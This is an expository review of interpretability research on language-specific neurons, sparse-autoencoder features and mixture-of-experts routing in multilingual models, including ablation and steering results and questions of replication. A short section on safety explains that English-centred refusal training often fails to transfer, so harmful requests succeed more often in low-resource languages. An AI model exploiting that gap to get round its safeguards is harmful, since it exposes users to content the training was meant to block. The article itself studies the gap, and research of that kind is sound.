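# Language identity as a separable structure inside multilingual models, and what it means for safety training

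## Neurons, experts and what it means to be separable

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. Its developers train one set of weights for all the languages, rather than building a separate part for each. The training text is a large mixture, usually with far more English than anything else, and the network learns to predict how a text continues. Researchers have found parts of such models that matter mostly for one language. Switching off a small group of these parts can ruin a model's Chinese while leaving its Spanish nearly intact. Parts that matter for only one subject or skill, such as biology or arithmetic, have proved harder to find. This difference matters for safety because developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mostly through English examples, and users then write to those models in languages such as Bengali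 or Swahili.

### From text to tokens, layers and neurons

Before the network processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. "Unhappiness" might become "un", "happi" and "ness". Each token is turned into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the hidden state. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, has 32. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token by itself. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One of those tokens becomes the next piece of output, and the process repeats with the longer text.

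The neurons sit in the feed-forward part. In the standard form, which Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write out in full, a neuron takes the hidden state x, forms a weighted sum and passes the result through a simple function σ:

activation = σ(w · x + b)

Training sets the weights w and the offset b. The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The neuron then multiplies a second list of weights by its activation and adds the product to the hidden state. So w determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the second list determines how the neuron affects later computation. Most recent models use a gated version, which multiplies the activation by another weighted sum before applying the second list.

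Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, count about 352,000 of these units in the smallest LLaMA-2 model and 2.29 million in the largest. In their rough account of the layers, the bottom ones bring text from different languages into a common internal form, close to that of English, and the top ones turn the result back into the tokens of a particular language. The model processes different languages most alike in the middle layers.

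A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward part of a layer into several parallel blocks, called experts. A router scores all the experts for each token, and only the best-scoring few run. The layer then adds up their outputs, usually weighted by the scores. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines models that typically send each token to four or eight experts, and one that sends it to two. This design lets developers add weights without a matching rise in the computation per token. Developers often penalize uneven use of the experts during training, which spreads tokens more evenly among them and makes some experts partly redundant.

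Whether an expert or neuron counts as language-specific depends on the measure used. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares how much routing weight each expert gets on Hebrew and English tokens, and treats a relative difference beyond 0.1 as specialisation. By that measure, 18 of the 128 experts in a model called Nemotron specialise in Hebrew, 16 specialise in English and 94 are shared. A stricter cut-off would leave fewer specialists. The result also depends on whether we examine experts or neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds neurons for several domains inside the same expert, so a search at the level of experts can miss specialisation among neurons.

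### Safety training

After its first training, a model will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one, so developers train it again. They show it requests with good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and reward the answers that human raters or a grading model prefer. This second training adjusts the same weights that the first one set, without anyone choosing which neurons should change.

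*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) contained only English. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the slant toward English is cultural as well as linguistic, so translating the English examples would not remove it.

### The claim

The claim to test is that language-specific components replicate more reliably than capability-specific ones. A capability-specific component would be a neuron or expert tied to a subject such as medicine or a skill such as arithmetic, whatever language the text is in.

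*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) recounts that early multilingual studies reported experts that mainly served particular languages. Later analyses of general-purpose models found that routing follows human subject categories only weakly. Experts may still have specialities, since *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes some that do very narrow jobs, such as rejoining fragments of words, and one that completes the rules of role-playing games. "Biology" may be too broad a category to match how a model divides its work. If so, a failure to find biology neurons would be evidence that biology is not a single unit in the model, but the model could still have components for something narrower.

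### Four senses of separable

Researchers use "separable" for at least four different findings, and much apparent disagreement comes from moving between them.

A property is decodable when a simple classifier can read it from the model's activations. A component is selective when it is active mostly for one language or subject. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) measures selectivity by a neuron's share for each domain, which is its average activation size on that domain divided by the sum of its averages on all domains. A neuron that averages 7 on Chinese and 1 each on English, Spanish and computer code has a Chinese share of 0.7. A neuron equally active on all four domains has a share of 0.25 for each, and the paper sets the threshold for strong preference at 0.60. Tang and colleagues instead record how often a neuron's activation exceeds zero in each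 language, and pick the neurons whose frequencies are concentrated in one or two languages.

A set of components is detachable when removing it harms the model's performance in one language or subject but not in the others. Two sets are disjoint when they share no components. The usual measure of overlap divides the number of shared components by the number of distinct components in the two sets combined, which gives 0 for disjoint sets and 1 for identical ones.

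None of these guarantees the next. Armstrong and colleagues could decode four groups of academic subjects with over 85% accuracy, yet none of the 939,008 neurons in three models passed the 0.60 threshold for selectivity. This is possible because a classifier can combine thousands of slight preferences, each far too weak to make its neuron a specialist.

Selective neurons may not be detachable. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method of Tang and colleagues to Llama-3.1-8B, the method assigned 61 neurons to English. Disabling them raised the model's loss on English by 0.004 nats. (Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A rise of one nat cuts this probability, on average, to about 37% of what it was, and a rise of 0.004 nats hardly changes it.) Disabling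 the 871 neurons assigned to Japanese raised the loss on Japanese by 2.17 nats, so the method does find important neurons for some languages.

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) reports a similar failure, measured by test scores. Switching off the English neurons that the activation method had picked in LLaMA-2 7B only changed accuracy on an English exam from 45.79% to 45.76%. Removing neurons chosen by their estimated contribution to the output had a much larger effect. Without the Vietnamese set, the score on a Vietnamese reading test fell from 37.2% to 22.3%. A neuron can be active whenever a language appears and still add little that the rest of the network does not supply.

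The Chinese neurons that Tang and colleagues found are imperfectly detachable, and they overlap with the Japanese neurons. About a quarter of the neurons found for the two languages belong to both. GPT-4 graded a large LLaMA-2 model's answers from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese set lowered scores for Chinese answers by 1.84 points and for any other language by at most 0.63. The Japanese set is less detachable, since removing it lowered Chinese scores by 1.09 points and Japanese scores by 1.02.

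Sets of neurons can be nearly disjoint without being detachable. Armstrong and colleagues' sets for different subjects overlap by less than 1.7%, but removing one tends to hurt the other subjects too. Low overlap is also weak evidence of separability, because two random sets, each with 2% of a model's neurons, would overlap by only about 1% by the same measure.

### Reading a damage table

Detachment is the strongest of these findings and the one that matters for switching things off. The following example illustrates it with invented numbers. A researcher picks four equally large sets of neurons, one each for Spanish, Chinese, biology and history. She disables one set at a time and runs all four tests, with the biology and history tests in English. Without the Spanish set, the Spanish score falls from 70% to 38%, a loss of 32 points. Disabling a random set of the same size lowers the score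 by 2 points. She subtracts those 2 points, because any network gets a little worse when it loses thousands of neurons, and records a loss of 30.

| Set removed | Spanish | Chinese | Biology | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chinese | 1 | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Biology | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| History | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

In the four language entries at the top left, the losses are concentrated on the diagonal. Removing a language's set lowers performance in that language by 32 points on average and in the other language by 1 point, a ratio of 32 to 1. The four subject entries at the bottom right are nearly uniform, with average losses of 8.5 points on the diagonal and 7.5 off it, a ratio of about 1.1. The history set is clearly important, since the model does worse on everything without it, but it is no more specific to history than to biology. A researcher who had run only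 the history test would have seen a loss of 8 points and might have wrongly concluded that the set was specific to history.

Real measurements look much like this, with sharply diagonal tables for languages and subject ratios never above 2.4 in the three models Armstrong and colleagues studied. The sizes of the entries still matter when interpreting a ratio. In their language tables, the average off-diagonal damage is within 0.06 nats of zero, and dividing by a number that small can turn a trivial difference into a huge ratio. The language tables also measure loss, while the subject tables measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so we can compare the shapes of the tables but not the sizes of their entries.

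Researchers "remove" a neuron in different ways, and the choice can decide the result. Many set its activation to zero, while others replace it with the neuron's average activation on languages other than the one being studied. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the full distribution of each neuron's activations across languages, including negative values, and identifies 188 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Setting these neurons to zero raises the loss on English by only 0.011 nats, but substituting their average from other languages raises it by 1.47. Most of them have slightly negative activations on English text, so setting them to zero barely changes their values.

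To check whether averaging does damage only because it moves neurons far from their original values, the researchers shifted random neurons in the same layers equally far, relative to their normal variation. Averaged over seven languages, the random shifts did about 1% as much damage, and they hurt all languages alike. The English result therefore depends on which neurons the researchers moved. This also means a flat row in an older table made by zeroing neurons is weak evidence that a language has no neurons of its own.

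### What it means to replicate

A finding can replicate in two ways. Another study may find the same pattern, such as a diagonal table or neurons near the input and the output, or it may identify largely the same neurons. Replicating the pattern is enough to support a claim about how models are organised, but anyone who wants to edit or monitor particular neurons needs those same neurons to recur.

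Four things can vary between one study and the next: the corpus, the method, the model and the training run.

For languages, the two levels differ most clearly when the selection method changes, because the pattern of damage stays broadly similar while most of the selected neurons change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activation-frequency method selects 4,587 neurons and the newer distribution method selects 2,972. Both produce broadly diagonal damage tables, with a weak English row under the older method and a weak Chinese row under the newer one. The two lists share 989 neurons, far more than the 30 or so expected by chance, but only 15% of all the neurons selected by either method. Smaller changes to the method have less effect, and when the researchers replaced their measure of overlap between distributions with closely related ones, 92% to 99% of the combined list stayed the same.

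Neurons can be tested on a new corpus in two ways. The first is to choose them on one corpus and measure the damage on another. Language tables hold up well under this test. The distribution method chose its neurons on Wikipedia articles and got the same shape on a separate collection of translated sentences. The second, harder test is to choose the neurons afresh on each corpus. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the tendency to give false answers, using Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 348,160 neurons. It trained a classifier that keeps as few neurons as possible, separately on each of three sets of questions. The classifier beat chance on all three and kept between four and ten neurons each time, but the three lists had little in common. One pair shared four neurons, another shared one, and the third shared none.

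Their explanation applies well beyond false answers. Of the 22 neurons on the three lists, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with another neuron elsewhere in the network. A sparse classifier, which uses few neurons, keeps one of these correlated neurons and drops the rest, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps. Cavus and colleagues therefore say that any claim to have located a behaviour in particular neurons should pass five checks: correlation with other neurons, stability under resampling, agreement between sparse and dense classifiers, comparison with random neurons, and overlap across datasets and models.

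Tang and colleagues found the diagonal pattern for languages in models from several developers (LLaMA-2, BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2). The location of the language neurons is less settled. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) ranks neurons differently from Tang and colleagues but also finds the language neurons in the first and last layers, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find Spanish and Chinese neurons mainly in the last layers of instruction-tuned models.

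Neuron 500 in one model bears no relation to neuron 500 in a separate model, but the two can be matched when one model descends from the other. Le and Li took the sets of neurons they had found in a base model and disabled the same neurons in its chat version. Disabling the Vietnamese set lowered the reading test score by 12 points, compared with 15 in the base model. Disabling the English set lowered the exam score by only about 3 points, compared with 11 in the base model.

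Changing the training run is the most demanding test, because only the random seed differs. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed. For each neuron, they searched every other model for a partner that was active on the same text, using 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had convincing partners, depending on model size. None of the language studies described here retrained a multilingual model from a new seed, so it remains open whether language-specific neurons would have partners more often. The case for the claim currently rests on patterns. Results for individual units are mixed for languages too. The language evidence compares methods, while the evidence on false answers compares datasets, so the two cannot settle which is more stable.

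### Three questions about safety

If safety training in English mainly changed components that only English uses, a request in Thai would bypass those changes. If the training mainly changed the shared middle layers, refusal should carry over to Thai, at least to the extent that the model converts Thai text into the shared form. We can therefore use a model's layout to predict its behavior, and these predictions lead to three questions.

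*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that training a model to refuse in English does not reliably make it refuse in other languages. How well the training transfers could still vary widely between languages and models.

Where refusal does carry over between languages, it may rely on the same internal mechanism in each. Candidates include shared neurons and the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activation on harmful requests and on harmless ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds only a weak connection between harmful prompts in low-resource languages and the model's internal representation of harm in English, though its evidence is correlational.

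Harmful requests succeed more often in low-resource languages, which have little text and few tools for training models. Developers may have supplied too few safety examples in the language, or the model may be too weak in the language to detect the harm. More safety data in the language would address the first cause but might do little about the second.

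## Neurons that respond to one language

In most searches for language-specific neurons, researchers either start from or dispute language activation probability entropy, a method that Tang and colleagues published in 2024.

### The entropy method

Tang and colleagues gave a model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language. For every neuron, they recorded the fraction of tokens on which its activation was above zero, which gives one frequency per language. They divided each frequency by the sum of that neuron's frequencies, so that the resulting shares p add up to 1, and then computed the entropy of the shares:

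H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is zero when one language has the entire share. It is highest, at the logarithm of the number of languages, when all languages have equal shares. The table shows the calculation for an invented neuron.

| Language | Frequency | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Spanish | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.216 |
| Japanese | 0.16 | 0.200 | 0.322 |
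| Total | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.722 |

The neuron's entropy is about 0.72 nats, against a maximum of 1.39 for four languages. The method ranks all the neurons in the model by entropy and keeps the lowest 1%, so whether it keeps this one depends on the entropies of the others.

Selecting neurons by entropy alone would also include ones that are rarely active. If every frequency in the table were ten times smaller, the shares and the entropy would stay the same, but the neuron would be active on only 6% of Chinese tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore added a threshold, the 95th percentile of all the activation frequencies in the model. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, this was 0.515. The invented neuron exceeds it for Chinese but not for Japanese, so it would count only as a Chinese neuron. A neuron that exceeds the threshold for two languages counts as a neuron for both.

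Whether a neuron counts as specific to one language depends on which languages are compared. A neuron that is active on French and Italian text looks specific to French if the comparison leaves out Italian.

### What switching them off did

Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. Predictions got worse mostly in the language whose neurons they had removed. Other ways of choosing neurons worked less well. Choosing them by average activation instead of frequency produced sets whose removal also hurt prediction in other languages, and choosing those active more than 95% of the time gave no clear pattern. As the researchers enlarged the French set, up to 10% of all neurons, predictions kept getting worse in French and also worsened in Spanish, but changed much less in the remaining languages.

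The pattern is weaker in the written answers that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10. The Chinese set stands out there, but several others do not. The table shows how many points the largest LLaMA-2 model lost in three of the languages.

| Set removed | French | Spanish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 |
| Spanish | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| Vietnamese | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Random | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

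Removing the Spanish set lowered grades slightly more in French than in Spanish, and removing the Vietnamese set lowered them about equally in all three languages. The unmodified model scored only between 3.5 and 4.2 in these languages, so the grades had little room to fall and are probably noisy. Even so, a set of neurons that looks cleanly separable when the model is tested on predicting the next token can look much less so when it is tested on writing an answer.

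In one example, the intact model answered normally when asked in simplified Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Everest. Without its Chinese neurons, it mixed traditional Chinese characters with English sentences, and at one point put Latin letters inside the mountain's Chinese name. It had lost control of the language, though it still wrote about climbing Everest.

In the largest LLaMA-2 model, the method identified 836 English neurons, compared with about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other six languages. Tang and colleagues guessed that the dominant language of the training text needs fewer neurons of its own.

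### Which layers they lie in

In that model, the second layer holds about 7,000 of the roughly 23,000 language-specific neurons. Layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues compared these counts with how similarly the model represents translations of the same text. The similarity rises quickly in the first layers, peaks, and then declines towards the output, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. This pattern fits their account, in which text passes through a form shared across languages, but cannot establish it.

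Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, found a similar layout with a different method. Using 500 texts in each of six languages, they averaged each neuron's output over each text and scored how well this average separated the target language from the rest. They kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, whose output drops when the target language appears. Both groups were mainly in the first and last few layers, in models from three families.

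They use "neuron" in a broader sense than the one used here. They count 1.36 million neurons in the smallest LLaMA-2 model, compared with Tang and colleagues' 352,000, so their lists must include units other than feed-forward neurons.

Kojima and colleagues also report that no two languages shared more than 5% of their neurons. In a small model called XGLM, each language's list has 2,000 of the 221,184 neurons, so two random lists would share about 18. The real lists share between 21 and 93. French and Chinese share the most, while Chinese and Japanese share only 27. Overlap this small may be weak evidence of how languages are related.

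Language-specific neurons are distributed differently in newer models. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied the entropy method to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and two sizes of Aya Expanse, a model family built to be multilingual. They found few of these neurons near the input. In Llama-3.1-8B, most are in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with a peak at layers 27 and 28.

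Because the method was the same, the difference probably comes from the models or their training text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* supports this explanation. It reports that the entropy method, run on Llama-3.1-8B with seven languages, places 67% of the language-specific neurons in the last eight layers and only 3% in the first four. These neurons have therefore been found concentrated near the output in both old and new models, but whether they are also concentrated near the input depends on the model.

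Comparing 21 languages also shows that related languages share neurons. Swedish and Danish have 290 in common in Llama-3.1-8B, about two thirds or more of each language's list. Languages in non-Latin scripts tend to have longer lists, with 1,492 neurons for Tibetan and 781 for Hindi, compared with 269 for French. They also share few neurons with Latin-script languages. Gurgurov and colleagues suspect that the writing system plays a part, which experiments with romanised text can test.

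### Changing the output language

Activating neurons gives a second kind of causal evidence. Models sometimes answer in the wrong language, typically English. When Tang and colleagues raised the activation of the intended language's neurons to its usual level for that language, the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, and the share of Vietnamese questions answered in Vietnamese rose from 60% to 97%. The graded quality of the answers improved in five of the six languages tested and fell slightly in Vietnamese.

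Kojima and colleagues gave their models no prompt and fixed the selected neurons at their median value for a target language. Averaged over six languages, the share of generated texts in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM and from 12% to 93% in a BLOOM model. In LLaMA-2 7B, which was trained almost entirely on English, it rose only from 15% to 36%.

The lowest-scoring neurons, whose output drops for the target language, strongly affect whether the model writes in that language. Fixing the outputs of the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons made BLOOM write Chinese in 89% of texts, compared with 1% for the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons.

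A model can respond in the right language without giving a sensible answer. Kojima and colleagues asked models to translate an English sentence "into a target language" without naming one. With its German neurons held at fixed values, LLaMA-2 7B produced German 66% of the time, and the translations were recognisable. XGLM tended to print the word "Deutsch". When the prompt did name a language, the models usually followed the prompt despite the intervention. Asked for German, LLaMA-2 produced German whichever other language's neurons the researchers fixed. However, when asked for Japanese with its Chinese neurons fixed, it produced Chinese 96% of the time.

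In a harder test, Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in each of the 21 languages and tried to force an answer in every other language. They succeeded 55% of the time when they switched off the neurons for the question's language and added the target language's usual activations, and 43% of the time when they only added the activations. Overwriting the target language's neurons with fixed values, as the earlier studies had done, also succeeded 43% of the time, even with the question's language switched off. Answers were much easier to force in well-resourced languages such as Chinese, Korean and German than in languages with little training text.

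The same researchers switched off the neurons for one language after another while asking questions in English. Without its English neurons, the model answered some questions in Spanish, French or Russian. After they switched off the French neurons too, most of the answers that changed language were in Russian. The model still gave some answers in English throughout, so these neurons are not the only thing that determines the output language. Controlling the output language also does not make the model more capable in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, failed to improve transfer between languages using such neurons.

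### Features instead of neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it an awkward unit for this kind of search. An alternative unit is the feature, which comes from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. A feature usually spreads over many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to many features.

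Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted the entropy method to about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model. They kept a feature only if it was active in at least 98% of the texts in one language and less than half as often in any other. Across 15 languages, 540 features passed, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were more common in the early to middle layers.

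Suppressing a language's features mainly harmed predictions in that language, and it affected other languages less than suppressing language-specific neurons did. The researchers also built a simple language detector that counts how many of each language's features are active on a text. It performed nearly as well as fastText, a standard language-identification program, while a version based on neurons did poorly. But in two Gemma 2 models, the neuron version did about as well as the feature version, so the advantage of features may depend on the model.

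*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removed just two features per language in one layer at a time, which mainly damaged the intended language. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several French features together hurt French more than their separate effects would suggest, without a similar effect on other languages. *LangFIR* (2026) ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B and found that removing features from later layers generally did more damage.

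Some features that pass the test for a language look more like features for a subject. Andrylie and colleagues describe "Korean" features that respond to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a "Thai" feature for the word "Thailand". The features listed for a language can therefore include some for topics that people often write about in it. One "Turkish" feature also responds to verb endings in Romance languages.

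English again behaved differently. In *LangFIR*, removing English features barely changed the loss on English in most layers, possibly because the model mixes English with general concepts. Andrylie and colleagues suspect instead that English features become narrower because English dominates the training text, and that they therefore fail a test requiring near-constant activity.

### Active or necessary?

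Le and Li object to choosing neurons by activity. In their view, a neuron is specific to a language only if the model needs it more for that language than for others, and activation frequencies cannot show this.

Their method, CRANE, starts from the model's output and works backwards. It divides the output score among the neurons that produced it, layer by layer, keeping the total constant, so that each neuron gets an estimated contribution for each text. It then looks for neurons whose contributions have an unusually heavy-tailed distribution in one language: small on most texts and very large on a few. These neurons are only candidates. The real test is to set them to zero and compare the damage across languages. (Le and Li count each column of the feed-forward weight matrices as a neuron, a slightly broader use of the word.)

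On LLaMA-2 7B, the Vietnamese neurons chosen by the entropy method failed this check. Removing them raised the score on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2% to 38.3%. Removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons instead lowered the score to 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had lost all measurable ability on the test.

The damage from removing CRANE's own sets is poorly confined to the target language, though. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered the English exam score by 10.6 points, almost as much as the 11.0 points from removing the English set. Removing the Chinese set lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 3.0. Le and Li give each set a score that rises with damage to the target language and falls with the worst damage to any other language. The Vietnamese set scores 0.47, the English set 0.33, and the Chinese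 set 0.08, which is below the 0.15 of its random control.

In the written answers, the random control for English scored 0.44 and CRANE's English set scored 0.53, a small difference for a method meant to isolate the neurons needed for English. Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive, and even this overstates how selective the Chinese neurons are.

Le and Li's case against the entropy method also looks weaker in a newer model. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used the same reading test on Llama-3.1-8B, but replaced each neuron's activation with its average in other languages instead of with zero. Doing this to the entropy method's Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score by 4.6 points, and doing it to its Japanese neurons lowered the score on a Japanese test of school mathematics by 23.6 points. Le and Li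 are right that a neuron can be active in a language without being necessary for it, but some neurons chosen by activity are necessary, and whether they appear so depends on the model, the test and the method of removal.

### Comparing whole distributions

The entropy method records only whether each activation is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses the activation values themselves. For each neuron, it builds a histogram of activations for each language from 100,000 tokens, then measures the overlap between every pair of histograms on a scale from 0 (no values in common) to 1 (identical). It then splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least and labels the neuron with the smaller group. It selects the neuron only if the overlap between every pair of languages from different groups is below a cut-off, about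 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B.

This catches a kind of neuron that the entropy method misses. Suppose a neuron is active on 2% of English tokens and on 60% of tokens in each of Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. It separates English sharply from the other three languages. But because those three share the activity evenly, its entropy is 1.15 nats, far above the 0.72 of the neuron in the first table, so the entropy method would not select it.

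About 70% of the English neurons that the distribution method finds in Llama-3.1-8B have a negative average activation on English text. Many of them behave much like signals that the text is not English.

Steering confirms the difference. When the researchers tried to switch English output into another language, overwriting the 61 English neurons from the entropy method worked 1% of the time. Overwriting English neurons with positive averages worked 15% of the time, and overwriting an equal number with negative averages worked 76% of the time. For switching into English, the entropy method's neurons did better, at 97% compared with 71% for the full set with negative averages. Producing English and switching out of it seem to rely on partly different neurons. The large effect of Kojima and colleagues' lowest-scoring neurons in BLOOM had already suggested that a drop in activation can carry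 information about the language.

The method found only 27 neurons for Chinese alone, and disabling them raised the loss on Chinese by just 0.009 nats. Another 376 neurons, 93% of all those linked to Chinese, are shared with other languages, and 232 of these are shared by Chinese and Japanese together. Disabling the 232 raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. So the model has neurons that it needs for Chinese, but it uses most of them for Japanese as well. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* had already proposed a separate class for neurons shared by several languages but not all.

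Averaged over seven languages on Wikipedia text, disabling the neurons on the new lists does 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron as disabling those on the entropy method's lists. Part of that advantage comes from how the researchers disabled the neurons. When they replaced activations with other-language averages, the loss on the target language rose by an average of 1.20 nats for the new lists and 0.57 for the old. When they set activations to zero, the increases, calculated from the paper's figures, were 0.37 for the new lists and 0.41 for the old. Zeroing the neurons on the new lists still does about 2.4 times as much damage per neuron because those lists are shorter, but it no longer does more damage in total.

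The improvement carries over to tasks. Disabling the English neurons from the new list lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 6.6 points on English reading and 12 points on English mathematics. Disabling the English neurons found by the entropy method lowered them by 0.3 and 0.4 points.

### Patterns and lists

The broad findings replicate well. Studies using several methods on models from many developers have found small groups of neurons or features whose removal harms one language, or a few related ones, more than others. Many of these neurons are near the output. The difficulty with English also recurs across studies. The close link between Chinese and Japanese appears in the LLaMA models and in Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual.

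The lists of neurons are much less stable. Two of the studies above allow a partial test, because both applied the entropy method to Llama-3.1-8B and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. One used Wikipedia and seven languages, and the other used a large web corpus and 21 languages. Both found the most language-specific neurons around layers 27 and 28, and both listed 61 English neurons. But the first listed 822 French neurons and the second 269, so at least 553 of the first set, about two thirds, are missing from the second. Some may have dropped out because the larger comparison included Italian and Portuguese. The studies differed in both corpus and languages, so we can't isolate the effect of the corpus from these figures.

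The effect of disabling neurons also depends on which method selected them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was most specific to the target language for the 989 neurons that both the entropy and distribution methods selected. Disabling them raised the loss by 0.27 nats on average on the target language and by 0.001 on other languages. Disabling the 3,598 neurons that only the entropy method selected raised the loss less on the target language (0.10) and more on other languages (0.02). Disabling the 1,983 that only the distribution method selected raised the loss on the target language slightly more than disabling the shared group did (0.30), with little effect on other languages (0.004). Anyone who needs particular neurons to monitor or edit would do best to start with those that both methods select.

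None of the experiments described here selects neurons separately on two corpora, with everything else held fixed, and counts how many appear in both sets. As noted earlier, none compares training runs either. Until both comparisons exist, a list of "the French neurons" describes one model, analyzed with one method and one set of comparison languages.

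## Experts that serve one language

Mixture-of-experts models make it easier to look for language-specific parts, because researchers can record which experts ran on French text and which ran on English. They still need a cut-off for calling an expert specific to a language, and several of the results below depend on that cut-off.

### Comparing a sentence with its translation

A sentence and its translation seldom have the same number of tokens, and the tokens don't match up one to one. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore compare whole sentences. For each token, the router turns its scores into weights, one per expert, that add up to 1. Averaging these weights over all the tokens in a sentence gives a profile of how heavily a layer relies on each expert. The researchers then measure how far this profile is from that of the English translation:

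divergence = (H(m) − h) / (ln E − h)

Here m is the average of the two profiles, H is entropy, h is the average of the two profiles' entropies, and E is the number of experts in the layer. The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the profiles are identical. The denominator is roughly the largest value the numerator could take. Routers concentrate their weights on fewer experts in later layers, and without dividing by this value, that trend would dominate the comparison between layers.

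The table shows the calculation for an invented model with four experts per layer. For simplicity, English has the same profile in both layers.

| Profile | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Divergence from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Swahili, middle layer | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Swahili, last layer | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

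### Convergence in the middle layers

Bandarkar and colleagues applied this measure to parallel sentences in English and 12 other languages. They used four open models: OLMoE (16 layers of 64 experts), Phi-3.5-MoE (32 layers of 16), GPT-OSS-20B (24 layers of 32) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (48 layers of 128).

The pattern is clearest in Qwen3, where every language starts far from English, comes closer in the middle layers and moves away again near the output. GPT-OSS behaves similarly. Phi-3.5-MoE fits only if we ignore its first two layers. Its first layer sends all languages to the same few experts, which the researchers could not explain. OLMoE, trained almost entirely on English, shows the pattern for French and Chinese but not for most of the languages it handles badly.

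Languages whose middle-layer routing is closer to that of English also score higher on Belebele, a reading test based on the same passages. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between divergence from English and accuracy runs from −0.80 to −0.95. It is weakest in GPT-OSS, at −0.40 to −0.60. Routing for Bambara, in which the models score close to chance, stays far from English throughout. More training text in a language could produce both the similar routing and the better scores, so these correlations don't show that one causes the other. Related languages such as Bengali and Assamese also have similar routing, even in the middle layers, but Bandarkar and colleagues found that relatedness explains only a small part of the trend.

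In the last layers, the tokens of a non-English sentence tend to share experts much more than the tokens of an English sentence do. A small group of experts probably handles most of the writing in other languages, while English is spread over many.

### Does zero overlap depend on the threshold?

To find specialised experts, Bandarkar and colleagues measured the share of tokens on which each expert ran in a given language and subtracted its share on the English sentences. They did the same for English mathematics problems and English medical questions, using the same English sentences as the baseline. An expert counted as specialised if the difference exceeded a threshold, and as a non-English expert if this happened for at least one language other than English.

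At thresholds of 0.3 or higher, no expert in any of the four models was specialised both for non-English text and for mathematics or medicine. The researchers call this "a very convincing display of language-task modularity".

The lack of overlap is less striking once we allow for chance. In GPT-OSS, 9 of the 768 experts passed for mathematics and 63 for other languages. Two random lists of those lengths would share 0.7 experts on average and would share none about 46% of the time. Finding no overlap across four models and two subjects is stronger evidence than finding none in a single case, but how much stronger depends on the length of the other lists.

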